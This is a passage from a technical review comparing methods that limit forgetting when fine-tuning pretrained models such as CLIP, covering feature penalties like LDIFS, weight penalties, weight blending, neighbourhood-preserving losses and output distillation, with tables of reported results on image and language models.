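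4. Join the five vectors and compute the squared distance between the two models' results.
5. Average this over the batch, multiply it by λ and add it to the classification loss.

```
for each batch of downstream images and labels:
    penalty = 0
    for each of the five layers:
        a = unit_length(flatten(original activations))
        b = unit_length(flatten(current activations))
        penalty = penalty + squared_distance(a, b)
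    loss = classification_loss + lam * mean(penalty)
    update the current encoder and head
```

In CLIP ViT-B/32, each layer produces 38,400 numbers per image, so five layers produce 192,000. Using every layer would take more memory. Taking features from a few intermediate points follows LPIPS, an earlier measure of how similar two pictures look, which compares their features inside a single frozen network.

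Dividing by the length gives every layer the same influence, however large its activations are. It also lets a layer double all its activations without being penalised. For two vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, where cos is the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is 0.99 at all five layers, each contributes 0.02 and the total is 0.1. Mukhoti and colleagues settled on λ = 10, which would turn this into an extra loss of 1. That is about the classification loss on an image whose correct category gets a probability of 37%, so even a small rotation of the features is heavily penalised.

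The penalty does not apply to the head, which can learn freely whether it starts as a caption head or a linear probe. In the runs on satellite photographs, LDIFS let the encoder's weights move further from the original than L2-SP did, but kept its features closer. The LDIFS models also forgot less on average, with similar downstream accuracy.

### Which layers to hold

On EuroSAT, Mukhoti and colleagues tried penalising movement in only the last layer's features, which are the only ones the head uses. This protected other tasks much less well than the five-layer penalty and did not keep the full set of features close to the original.

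A network can change its early layers and compensate in its later ones, leaving the final features the same on satellite photographs, but this compensation may not work on traffic signs. Keeping the intermediate features fixed as well rules out many of these compensating changes.

More recent work gives better results for penalising only the last layer. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet while penalising only the squared change in the final image representation. They compared models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether images with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other, with 1 meaning complete agreement. CKA with the original model fell to 0.40 after ordinary fine-tuning, but was 0.83 with WiSE-FT and 1.00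 with the last-layer penalty. They report that this simple penalty recovers most of the accuracy lost under distribution shift.

Even so, the representations had changed in detail. Morelli and colleagues used a small network trained on the original model to break them down into more specific visual features, and found that only 67% of the original features were still in use, compared with 19% after ordinary fine-tuning.

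The two studies don't really contradict each other, because they used different data and tests. Morelli and colleagues penalised drift on ImageNet's thousand categories and mainly tested the same task under distribution shift. Mukhoti and colleagues penalised drift on ten kinds of satellite photograph and tested unrelated tasks. Keeping the final features fixed across a thousand categories leaves the earlier layers much less freedom to change than keeping them fixed across ten, so someone with a narrow dataset has better reason to include several layers in the penalty.

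### When downstream images protect too little

LDIFS compares features only on downstream images, so its effect on other images is the main thing to check. Mukhoti and colleagues measured the feature distance on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs while fine-tuning on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite photographs. The penalty kept the features close to the original on all three datasets, even though it used only the satellite photographs. They conclude that the downstream images can be enough without outside data.

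The linear model helps explain this. Plain gradient descent changes the encoder only along directions present in the training inputs, and penalising feature movement on those inputs restricts change along the same directions. Features for other images can drift only to the extent that those images share a direction with the training inputs.

The protection fails when weight changes cancel out on the downstream images but not elsewhere. Suppose a feature is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the downstream images are satellite photographs that all have x = (1, 0.1), and every traffic sign has x = (0, 1). If w₁ falls by 0.1 and w₂ rises by 1, the feature changes by 1 on traffic signs but stays the same on satellite photographs, so the penalty is zero.

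Plain gradient descent on this one layer could not produce that change, because it would alter w₁ and w₂ in the ratio 1 to 0.1. That ratio need not hold in real fine-tuning, because the Adam optimiser rescales each weight's gradient separately, weight decay shrinks weights that have no effect on the downstream images, and in a deep network each layer's inputs change as earlier layers change.

In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) found that feature drift closely tracked forgetting. Xia fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 without a feature penalty, either in full or with LoRA, and used CKA to measure drift on about 200 unlabelled downstream images. Across 48 runs on satellite photographs and pets, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the zero-shot accuracy the models kept on CIFAR-100. CKA measured after the first of six passes over the data predicted the final accuracy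 ranking just as well.

The relative size of the weight change also did fairly well, with a correlation of −0.84, but it could be misleading. Training only the last block at a high learning rate changed the weights more than gentler training of the whole network, yet the first model kept 83.8% of its CIFAR-100 accuracy and the second kept 22.3%.

The same amount of drift did not mean the same thing on every dataset, however. Here are the settings that Xia selected by downstream validation accuracy, in order of CKA:

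| Downstream images | Training | CKA on downstream images | CIFAR-100 accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | Full | 0.676 | 21.8% |
| Traffic signs | Full | 0.711 | 7.0% |
| Textures | Full | 0.743 | 21.4% |
| Satellite photographs | Full | 0.802 | 41.2% |
| Traffic signs | LoRA | 0.876 | 67.2% |
| Satellite photographs | LoRA | 0.900 | 86.4% |
| Pets | LoRA | 0.935 | 97.7% |
| Textures | LoRA | 0.945 | 85.0% |

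With full fine-tuning, the traffic-sign model drifted slightly less on its own images than the pet model did on its own, but kept only a third as much accuracy on CIFAR-100. With LoRA, the texture model drifted slightly less than the pet model and also kept less CIFAR-100 accuracy. Photographs of cats and dogs are more like the animals and everyday objects in CIFAR-100 than traffic signs or textures are, so drift on them is probably a better indicator of lost CIFAR-100 accuracy.

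These were small runs on one family of models, and none of them penalised the drift that Xia measured. A measurement may become a less reliable sign of what happens elsewhere once training minimises it directly. The results of LDIFS itself are reassuring on average. The average on other tasks still fell after fine-tuning on only two downstream tasks, cars and house numbers, and by less than 0.3 points each time. Fine-tuning on handwritten digits, which are among the least varied images, raised the average, so a lack of variety doesn't reliably predict failure.

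The penalty doesn't need labels, so a user who knows that the model must still recognise traffic signs could compute it on a few hundred unlabelled pictures of them as well as on the downstream images. This is less convenient, but it would have penalised the cancelling change in the example.

### A feature penalty as a weight penalty

For small changes, a feature penalty is equivalent to a weight penalty that charges different amounts for different directions. Let φ(x, θ) be the features of image x, and let δ = θ − θ0 be the change in the weights. If δ is small, the features change roughly in proportion to it:

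φ(x, θ) − φ(x, θ0) ≈ J(x) δ

J(x) is the Jacobian, a table with one row per feature value and one column per weight. Each entry is the rate at which one feature value changes as one weight changes. Squaring the length of both sides and averaging over the images gives

average ‖φ(x, θ) − φ(x, θ0)‖² ≈ δᵀ M δ, where M = average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)

So M is the metric, the rule for measuring distance between weights. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) uses the same approximation to derive the Gauss-Newton method, a classic optimisation algorithm. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) describes the space of weights as inheriting its metric from a distance between the functions that the weights produce.

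All the penalties so far then have the same form:

| Penalty | Metric |
|---|---|
| L2-SP | The identity matrix, so every direction costs the same |
| EWC | One Fisher value per weight, estimated on old data |
| Feature penalty | The average of JᵀJ on the images in the penalty |

In the example with satellite photographs and traffic signs, the Jacobian is the input, (1, 0.1). For the cancelling change, the L2-SP penalty is 0.1² + 1² = 1.01 and the feature penalty is zero. If half the images used to compute the feature penalty were traffic signs, that penalty would be 0.5.

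Unlike EWC, the feature penalty accounts for how changes to different weights combine. For a network with 100 million weights, M would have 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store. But there is no need to build it, because comparing the two models' features gives the same result. The comparison also uses the current weights at every step, so it stays accurate after the model has moved too far for the approximation to hold.

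The bowl-shaped losses from the section on weight penalties show where a feature penalty would differ from weight blending. In each direction, the weights moved a fraction h / (h + λF) of the way to their fine-tuned values, where h was the downstream curvature and F was how strongly the penalty resisted movement in that direction. Suppose λ = 1 and the downstream loss and M share the same directions.

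In directions that alter features the head uses, h and F are roughly equal if the scales match, so the weights move about half of the way, as in a blend with α = 0.5. In directions that alter downstream features the head ignores, h is smaller than F. With h = 0.1 and F = 1, for example, the weights move only 0.09 of the way, whereas the blend would still move them half of the way. In directions that leave the downstream features unchanged, h and F are both zero, so neither the task nor the penalty has any effect.

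In this simplified picture, a feature penalty preserves more old knowledge than a blend does when that knowledge depends on features that are present in the downstream images but irrelevant to their labels. Colour might be such a feature if the labels depend only on shape. Neither method protects much against accidental movement in directions that the downstream images don't use, although a blend scales that movement down. L2-SP is safer for those directions because it pulls the weights towards their pretrained values whether or not any image uses them.

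Weight distance can still mislead. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) tracked networks trained from three random starts. Their weights moved further apart, but their outputs began close together and developed similarly.

### Preserving neighbours instead of points

LDIFS penalises any movement of an image's features from their pretrained positions. *Proxy-FDA* (Huang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is stricter than necessary, because much of a model's knowledge lies in which images it places near each other. In the original CLIP's features, for instance, white French bulldogs are close to white miniature poodles. A classifier trained to separate the breeds doesn't need the colour they share and may lose that information, even though it might help on another task.

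Their method, feature distribution alignment (FDA), preserves these neighbourhoods. For each image i in a batch, the original model's features determine its K nearest neighbours and its similarity to every other image. FDA then applies the following loss to the current features, for each pair of images i and j:

log(1 + exp(wᵢⱼ × (b − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)/τ)))

Here cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the cosine similarity of the current features, and training also adjusts b and τ. The coefficient wᵢⱼ is the original similarity of i and j if j was one of i's neighbours, and minus that similarity otherwise. The loss therefore pulls original neighbours together and pushes other images apart, with a strength that depends on their original similarity.

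In this example, τ = 0.1 and b = 5. A pair of neighbours with an original similarity of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the loss if their current similarity is 0.9, and 1.78 if it has fallen to 0.3. A pair of non-neighbours with an original similarity of 0.2 adds 0.51 if their current similarity is 0.3, and 1.17 if it has risen to 0.9.

This works only if each batch contains useful neighbours. Huang and colleagues fill each batch with four images from each of 16 easily confused categories. They set K above four so that every neighbourhood includes more than one category. Results were clearly worse when they chose the categories at random, and also when they recorded which images were neighbours but not how similar they were.

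Proxy-FDA extends FDA for small datasets. A small network, trained alongside the main model, generates synthetic features called proxies. It uses an attention layer to mix the features of an image's neighbours, then takes weighted averages of the results to make new neighbours. It makes new non-neighbours the same way. A separate loss trains the network to keep each proxy close to the group it came from and to make the proxies varied. The proxies expand a batch of 64 features to about 90, all of which enter the FDA loss. Adding a similar number of real images instead helped less, so the larger batch doesn't fully explain the benefit. However, the proxies still derive from downstream images, so they can't be relied on to represent content missing from those images.

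The FDA loss has two properties that a user might not expect from a method for preserving features.

It depends only on the angles between current features, so rotating all of them together leaves it unchanged, whereas LDIFS would penalise the rotation. A linear probe would be unaffected, but CLIP's zero-shot classification could fail, as in the earlier example of saloons and vans. Huang and colleagues measure forgetting with linear probes when they fine-tune the whole encoder, so anyone who needs zero-shot classification to keep working would need to test it separately.

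The FDA loss can also fall below its value for the original model, because it keeps pulling neighbours closer than they originally were. LDIFS, by contrast, is at its minimum of zero when the features are unchanged. FDA is therefore partly an additional training objective, which may be one reason why average linear-probe accuracy on other tasks rose with FDA, and by slightly more than with LDIFS. The higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that FDA preserved the original features more faithfully.

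### Distance between distributions

Huang and colleagues also looked for a distance that tracks forgetting better than the one in LDIFS. They chose the optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD), which compares two sets of features as whole distributions. Each set is like a collection of piles of sand, and optimal transport finds the way to rearrange one collection into the other with the least work, where moving sand further takes more work. OTDD also compares the groups that the features form, which Huang and colleagues define by clustering the features within each category.

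They tracked both distances while fine-tuning on EuroSAT. Methods that moved the features less, by either measure, generally forgot less. The exception was FDA, which moved individual features further than LDIFS did but forgot less. FDA stayed closer to the original features by OTDD, consistent with its lower forgetting, so they conclude that OTDD is the better indicator.

This is suggestive, but the argument depends on how a few methods rank on one downstream dataset, and FDA explicitly preserves the kind of group structure that OTDD measures. A simpler explanation is that distance from the original model treats helpful and harmful changes alike, so any method that improves the features will look worse by point-to-point distance than its results justify.

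### Penalising the outputs

Output distillation holds the model's answers in place instead of its features:

loss = task loss + λ × KL(original model's probabilities, current model's probabilities)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A well-known version of this penalty is Learning without Forgetting (Li and Hoiem, 2017). Suppose a user wants to teach an ImageNet classifier to label satellite photographs. The original model assigns each photograph probabilities over the ImageNet categories, even if none of them fits. The user adds a new head for the satellite categories, keeps the old one, and trains the network to predict the new labels while keeping the old head's probabilities close to the original ones.

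Like LDIFS, this requires only downstream images, but it constrains the features less. With ten categories and 768 features, a linear head's probabilities depend on at most nine independent combinations of the features, so the features can change in at least 759 directions without affecting the probabilities. With a thousand categories, there may be no such directions in the last layer's features, although earlier layers can still change in ways that compensate for each other.

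Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on several tasks in a row and found that Learning without Forgetting lost more linear-probe accuracy than LDIFS. Shenfeld and colleagues found that changes in outputs predicted forgetting much better than changes in activations did, but they measured forgetting by the model's own accuracy, which depends only on its outputs. A linear probe can also use surviving features that the old head did not use. Holding the features therefore makes sense if users will attach new classifiers to the encoder, while holding the outputs is more direct if they will use the model's existing answers, and it leaves the encoder freer to learn. Output penalties also suit language models, because most users see only the outputs and the penalty can compare probabilities on sample text.

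### Preserving the original model's faults

All these penalties keep the fine-tuned model close to the original, even where the original is wrong. Mukhoti and colleagues warn that biases and other undesirable behaviour can carry over. Weight penalties and blending have the same problem, but it is especially direct when a feature penalty is computed on the same images that the user wants the model to treat differently.

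For example, Ilharco and colleagues used pictures with misleading written notes to make CLIP less easily fooled by such notes. If a user applied LDIFS when fine-tuning on those pictures, the classification loss would move the features of a cat beside a note reading "dog" away from "dog", and the penalty would pull them back. Raising λ would preserve more of the original model, including this mistake. A possible solution, which would need testing, is to use the original model's features for the clean picture as the target for the picture with the note.

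Huang and colleagues warn that FDA could amplify the original model's biases as well as inherit them. The form of the loss suggests this could happen if, for example, the original model places photographs of nurses near photographs of women regardless of the nurses' gender. The loss would then treat these photographs as neighbours and pull them closer together.

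## Head-to-head results on image models

The algebra in the last two sections suggests blending should do best when the old and new tasks depend on the weights in similar ways, and penalties when they don't. The direct comparisons fit this prediction fairly well. But the papers that introduced each method mostly report the kind of retention it is good at, and they rarely compare whole curves.

### Weight and feature penalties on ten tasks

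Mukhoti and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of the two penalties. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 once for each combination of ten datasets and eight methods, then fitted linear probes for the other tasks. Each cell below gives probe accuracy on the downstream task, then the mean change in linear-probe accuracy (ΔLP) on the others. The mean covers eight other tasks, or seven after fine-tuning on ImageNet, whose categories overlap with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

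| Downstream task | Starting head | Ordinary fine-tuning | L2-SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Captions | 82.02 / −1.26 | 80.90 / −0.24 | 82.14 / +0.13 |
| ImageNet | Linear probe | 82.12 / −0.87 | 80.78 / −0.10 | 82.21 / +0.35 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Captions | 98.52 / −5.90 | 97.40 / −3.05 | 98.45 / +1.07 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Linear probe | 98.53 / −0.94 | 95.00 / +1.18 | 97.81 / +1.27 |
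| SVHN (house numbers) | Captions | 97.30 / −11.12 | 96.50 / −2.78 | 96.97 / −0.68 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Linear probe | 97.50 / −8.73 | 96.54 / −2.11 | 96.95 / −0.29 |
| Mean of all ten | Captions | 91.90 / −4.37 | 90.79 / −1.56 | 91.99 / +0.53 |
| Mean of all ten | Linear probe | 91.55 / −2.59 | 90.69 / +0.29 | 91.66 / +0.86 |

On average, LDIFS prevented forgetting at no cost in downstream accuracy. L2-SP prevented most of it but gave up about a point downstream.

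The starting head matters a great deal for ordinary fine-tuning and much less for LDIFS. After fine-tuning on traffic signs, LDIFS from a probe head does 7.2 points better on other tasks than ordinary fine-tuning from a caption head, but most of that gap comes from the difference in heads rather than the penalty. When both methods start from a probe head, the gap is 2.2 points.

LDIFS scored higher than L2-SP both downstream and on the other tasks in nine of the ten comparisons with caption heads and seven of the ten with probe heads. The training details describe a search over λ for LDIFS but none for L2-SP, which may have favoured LDIFS. But if raising λ always improves retention and lowers downstream accuracy, a poor choice of λ can't explain why L2-SP was behind on both, because weakening its penalty until it caught up downstream would leave it even further behind on retention.

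The two methods are harder to compare on Stanford Cars with a probe head. L2-SP gained 0.47 points on other tasks and reached 83.87% downstream accuracy, while LDIFS lost 0.18 points on other tasks but reached 85.26%. Either method could be ahead at equal downstream accuracy.

The positive averages reflect uneven changes across tasks. After fine-tuning on EuroSAT's satellite photographs with LDIFS and a probe head, probe accuracy rose by 3.03 points on house numbers and 2.66 on textures, the two tasks where the original features were weakest. Those two tasks account for more than half of the total gain. Accuracy rose by about half a point or less on MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and cars.

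The methods rank similarly on zero-shot accuracy after fine-tuning on EuroSAT. With caption heads, mean accuracy on the eight other tasks changed by −14.9 points for ordinary fine-tuning, −3.3 for L2-SP and +1.6 for LDIFS. Accuracy on RESISC45, the other set of overhead images, fell by 28.4, 8.3 and 4.1 points respectively.

LDIFS doesn't always protect the match between images and captions, though. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with LDIFS from a caption head, zero-shot accuracy on cars fell by 13.8 points, even though probe accuracy on cars rose by 0.5. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered zero-shot accuracy on cars by 46.1 points, so the penalty prevented most of this loss, but anyone using captions would still notice the remainder.

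### Other pretrained models

To check that the result was not peculiar to one model, Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned nine models on ImageNet and probed them on textures, satellite photographs, traffic signs, landscapes from above and house numbers. The models included FLAVA, which learned from images and text, and DINOv2 and the masked autoencoder (MAE), which learned from images alone. These are five of the nine, all starting from a probe head:

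| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | L2-SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 78.45 / −3.40 | 76.13 / −1.54 | 78.16 / −0.11 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.91 / −1.52 | 86.87 / −0.43 | 87.85 / +0.22 |
| FLAVA ViT-B/16 | 81.36 / −3.04 | 80.11 / −1.10 | 81.61 / +0.04 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 87.90 / −1.40 | 87.02 / −0.19 | 87.91 / +0.13 |
| MAE ViT-B/16 | 83.81 / −4.36 | 82.84 / −3.03 | 83.76 / −0.94 |

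On all nine models, LDIFS forgot less than L2-SP and scored 0.8 to 3.1 points higher on ImageNet. It never fell more than 0.3 points below ordinary fine-tuning. Only the smaller MAE model lost much on other tasks with LDIFS.

The choice of tests affects these figures because a large gain on one task can hide much of the forgetting on others. For CLIP ViT-B/32 with a caption head, ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet lost an average of 1.26 points over seven tasks, but 3.02 over the five used here, which exclude cars and handwritten digits. For both averages to be right, those two tasks must have gained about six points between them. Probe accuracy on the digits was already 98.65%, so they could have gained at most 1.35 points, and the rest would have to come from cars.

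### Blending against the feature penalty

A small experiment in the appendix of the LDIFS paper comes closest to a direct test of blending against LDIFS. Mukhoti and colleagues blended the original CLIP with models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, EuroSAT and SVHN using each fine-tuning method. They measured the mean ΔLP on cars, textures, traffic signs, aerial landscapes and handwritten digits. The arrows run from the unblended model to the blend.

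| Fine-tuning method | Starting head | CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Captions | −1.67 → −0.10 | −5.62 → −1.23 | −10.98 → −7.20 |
| Ordinary | Linear probe | −1.49 → −0.01 | −4.08 → −0.76 | −9.20 → −4.11 |
| L2-SP | Captions | +1.58 → +1.64 | −1.77 → −0.12 | −2.65 → −0.66 |
| L2-SP | Linear probe | +1.49 → +1.96 | −0.87 → +0.08 | −2.13 → −0.23 |
| LDIFS | Captions | +1.53 → +1.99 | +0.83 → +1.20 | −0.57 → +0.12 |
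| LDIFS | Linear probe | +1.72 → +2.01 | +1.24 → +1.96 | −0.18 → +0.33 |

LDIFS without blending kept more pretrained knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning with blending in every column, whichever head the models started from. The gap is widest on SVHN, where blending with probe heads cut forgetting from 9.20 to 4.11 points, compared with 0.18 for LDIFS alone. On CIFAR-10, blending removed essentially all the forgetting, and LDIFS was ahead only because its features had improved on the other tasks.

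Blending also improved every model trained with a penalty, so the two methods can complement each other. On SVHN, starting from a probe head, L2-SP followed by blending reached −0.23, about the same as LDIFS alone.

But Mukhoti and colleagues may not have used the best α for blending. They chose it by accuracy on held-out downstream data, without considering how much old knowledge the blend kept. This rule probably hurts blending most on SVHN, where the original features are so poor that even a small share of the original weights could lower downstream accuracy. The rule would then choose an α close to 1 and leave most of the forgetting in place.

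The table doesn't give downstream accuracy after blending. If the search for α included the unblended model, the chosen blends should have been about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning or slightly better. LDIFS with probe heads was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning by 0.47 points on CIFAR-10, 0.65 on EuroSAT and 0.55 on SVHN. A fair test would lower α until blending also lost about half a point. On SVHN, that blend would need to recover nearly four more points of probe accuracy to match LDIFS. It may well fall short, but checking this would require results across a range of α values.

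The unblended figures in the table also don't match the averages of the separate scores that Mukhoti and colleagues report for these five tasks elsewhere in the paper. For CIFAR-10, the separate scores average −2.97 for ordinary fine-tuning with a caption head, but the table gives −1.67. For LDIFS with a probe head, they average +0.38, but the table gives +1.72. Separate runs might explain this. I would ignore differences of a point or so here, but the gap on SVHN is too large to dismiss that way.

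And of course they designed LDIFS, which gave them more reason to look for its best settings than for blending's.

The missing comparison would need only five training runs. Someone could fine-tune on SVHN at five values of λ, including zero, blend each result at eleven values of α, and plot probe accuracy on the other tasks against accuracy on SVHN. The plot would show the curve for each method alone and the best combination of the two. Newer hybrid methods don't settle the question either. For example, *MERGETUNE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) continues training a fine-tuned model with a weight penalty, not a feature penalty.

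### What a lower α can recover

Two studies from late 2026 show how much blending the weights can recover on other categories when α is not chosen by downstream accuracy alone. Neither study tested a penalty on feature drift.

Xia fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on 1,600 satellite photographs from EuroSAT and measured how much of its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 survived:

| Method | EuroSAT accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy kept |
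|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 85.1% | 100% |
| Training the last block only | 88.6% | 97.1% |
| Full fine-tuning, then a blend at α = 0.5 | 94.5% | 90.8% |
| LoRA | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 97.2% | 41.2% |

The blend came from a new set of full fine-tuning runs. Before blending, these runs kept 43.9% of the original model's 61.33% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Blending raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from about 27% to about 56% but lowered EuroSAT accuracy by nearly three points. No row is better than another in both columns, so the choice depends on how much EuroSAT accuracy the user needs. LoRA's results were close to the blend's.

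LDIFS looks much better than the blend, but the results come from different studies, so the comparison shouldn't carry much weight. Fine-tuning on EuroSAT from a caption head with LDIFS raised zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.2 points and gave up only 0.2 on EuroSAT. However, Mukhoti and colleagues had twelve times as many training images and used a different recipe, and their ordinary fine-tuning also did less damage to CIFAR-100 (a loss of about 25 points, against 34).

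Blending can improve results on held-out data without lowering the score on the new task when the two are closely related. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports fine-tuning a large CLIP-style model on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, and also testing it on a held-out set of birds. With one training method, an equal blend raised the main score on the held-out birds from 71.6 to 82.3 and the score on the training species from 91.1 to 91.5. With a second method, the held-out score rose from 76.0 to 82.0 and the training-species score from 91.2 to 91.5.

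The downstream and held-out bird tasks probably depend on many of the same features, which is the case where the algebra favours a blend. Satellite photographs and everyday objects have less in common, and blending could recover accuracy on one only by losing some on the other.

### Results under distribution shift

Blending works best when the task stays the same and only the style of the images changes. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with an L2-SP penalty on the whole network at a range of strengths, and plotted ImageNet accuracy against mean accuracy on five test sets with shifted distributions. They drew the same plot for blends of the pretrained model and one fine-tuned without the penalty, and the blends had a better curve, which no penalty strength matched.

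Varying the learning rate, the length of training or the stopping point did not match the best blends either. For instance, raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ gained five points on ImageNet but lost eight under shift. Only methods that average weights, including the moving averages described earlier, reached the blending curve. The pattern held with more varied training images, made by random cropping, flipping and colour changes.

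This comparison is better designed than the blending experiment in the LDIFS paper because it covers many settings of each method rather than just one. But its penalty acted on weights rather than features, so it provides little evidence about LDIFS.

Wortsman and colleagues tried output distillation only while training a linear head on a frozen encoder, where experiments take little compute. Distillation usually did slightly better than a weight penalty on the head, and blending did as well as or better than both. Because the encoder was frozen, its features couldn't change, so a feature penalty and ΔLP would both be zero throughout. The experiment therefore compares only ways of protecting the classifier.

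This explains much of the apparent conflict between the two papers. Part of blending's improvement under distribution shift comes from combining two heads that make different mistakes. That part adds nothing to ΔLP, because a linear probe discards both heads and fits a new one.

LDIFS leaves the head free to specialise in the downstream photographs, so a model could keep excellent features for traffic signs and still get worse at recognising sketches of lemons. Radford and colleagues saw this kind of loss when they trained a new ImageNet head on a frozen encoder.

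The two papers' results for L2-SP are still in some tension. Blending beat L2-SP under distribution shift, but L2-SP alone kept more pretrained knowledge on unrelated tasks after fine-tuning on SVHN, with a mean ΔLP of −2.13 against −4.11 from probe heads. This is roughly what one would expect from the bowl-shaped losses.

I would not rely too heavily on L2-SP's advantage, though. Its accuracy on SVHN was about a point below that of ordinary fine-tuning, so some of the advantage may come simply from changing the model less. After fine-tuning on EuroSAT, L2-SP and blending had nearly the same results on the other tasks, at −0.87 and −0.76.

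Feature penalties can also help under distribution shift, as the last-layer penalty tested by Morelli and colleagues showed. Their own method, SAE-FT, uses a more selective penalty. It discourages changes that the original model's visual features can't express, and it discourages features that were inactive for an image from becoming active. They report that SAE-FT matched or beat the best existing methods on ImageNet and its shifted versions, and that its features transferred better to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

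They also tested how well the small network they had trained on the original model's representations could reconstruct those of the other models:

| Model | Variation the network could not reconstruct | Original features still in use |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 22% | 100% |
| Last-layer feature penalty | 23% | 67% |
| WiSE-FT | 65% | 43% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 128% | 19% |

A figure above 100% means the reconstruction was worse than predicting nothing. The blend had drifted much further than the penalised model. Yet blends do very well under distribution shift, so doing well there doesn't require low drift. Low drift seems to matter more when attaching new classifiers to the encoder, which is how Mukhoti and colleagues measured retention.

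### Preserving neighbours

Huang and colleagues repeated the ten-task evaluation for FDA and Proxy-FDA, their penalties that preserve which images lie near each other. Averages over the ten downstream tasks, with probe heads for all four penalties, were as follows:

| Method | Downstream accuracy | Mean ΔLP on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | 90.69 | +0.29 |
| LDIFS | 91.66 | +0.86 |
| FDA | 91.86 | +1.39 |
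| Proxy-FDA | 91.82 | +1.54 |

Both new methods had a positive average after every one of the ten downstream tasks, including the two on which LDIFS had lost a little:

| Method | Fine-tuned on Stanford Cars | Fine-tuned on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| LDIFS | 85.26 / −0.18 | 96.95 / −0.29 |
| FDA | 85.36 / +1.02 | 96.96 / +0.67 |
| Proxy-FDA | 84.69 / +1.26 | 96.65 / +0.92 |

FDA did better than LDIFS both downstream and on the other tasks in seven of the ten cases. In the remaining three, its retention was higher but its downstream score was slightly lower. Adding the proxies raised retention by another 0.15 points on average, with about the same downstream accuracy.

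Huang and colleagues' figures for ordinary fine-tuning, L2-SP and LDIFS match those of Mukhoti and colleagues to the second decimal place, so they almost certainly come from the earlier paper and not from new runs. They therefore don't independently confirm the LDIFS results. The new methods were also tuned more, because Huang and colleagues chose λ and the number of neighbours separately for each dataset, whereas the LDIFS results all use λ = 10. The new methods' average advantage of 0.5 to 0.7 points could be partly due to this extra tuning.

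The Proxy-FDA paper's only comparison with WiSE-FT uses at most 16 training images per class. A model trained with Proxy-FDA improved more than WiSE-FT as the number of images grew. But that model used prompt tuning, which trains a few added input vectors and leaves the network's own weights unchanged, while WiSE-FT fine-tuned the whole network. The larger improvement could therefore come from Proxy-FDA or from prompt tuning.

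Huang and colleagues also added the Proxy-FDA feature penalty to CLIPood, a method that already keeps a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned models. They trained on some of the categories in each of eleven datasets, with 16 images per category, and tested on the rest. On the new categories, CLIPood was more accurate than the original CLIP by 0.28 points without the penalty and by 2.33 points with it. The penalty also raised accuracy on the training categories, from 83.91% to 84.33%. Combining a feature penalty with weight averaging therefore worked better than weight averaging alone, as it had on all three tasks in the earlier experiment, which used LDIFS followed by blending.

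## Results on language models

Researchers studying forgetting in language models have mostly tested weight blending, weight penalties and penalties on the model's outputs. Penalties on internal features are rarer, though a few recent ones use sparse autoencoders. We can't tell from these studies whether LDIFS would beat WiSE-FT on a language model, but they do test blending and L2-SP on models with billions of weights.

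### Blending after instruction tuning

A base language model has only learned to continue text. Instruction tuning trains it further on example requests and answers so that it responds usefully to requests. In *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three base models on Dolly, a set of requests for tasks that include summarising, brainstorming and answering questions. They scored the fine-tuned models on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 marks answers to 80 open-ended questions from 1 to 10.

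| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Penalty toward zero | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| L2-SP | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| Penalty toward zero, then blending | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| L2-SP, then blending | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

Blending raised the score in all six comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.29. To see how much scores vary by chance, Hao and colleagues repeated one of the Llama runs with five random seeds and got scores from 5.84 to 6.01, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Two runs of the same method could therefore differ by as much as the smallest gain, but chance is a less likely explanation for gains in all six comparisons.

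The table omits ordinary fine-tuning followed by blending, which is WiSE-FT. Every blend used a model fine-tuned with a penalty, so the scores don't show how much blending would achieve alone.

The penalty toward zero scored higher than L2-SP on MT-Bench for Llama and Qwen, both before and after blending, even though decay toward zero did far more damage than L2-SP in the image experiments of Li and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because that damage was to performance on the original task, whereas MT-Bench measures the downstream task. The gaps before blending were also small, with the penalty toward zero ahead by 0.06 on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen, and L2-SP ahead by 0.06 on Gemma.

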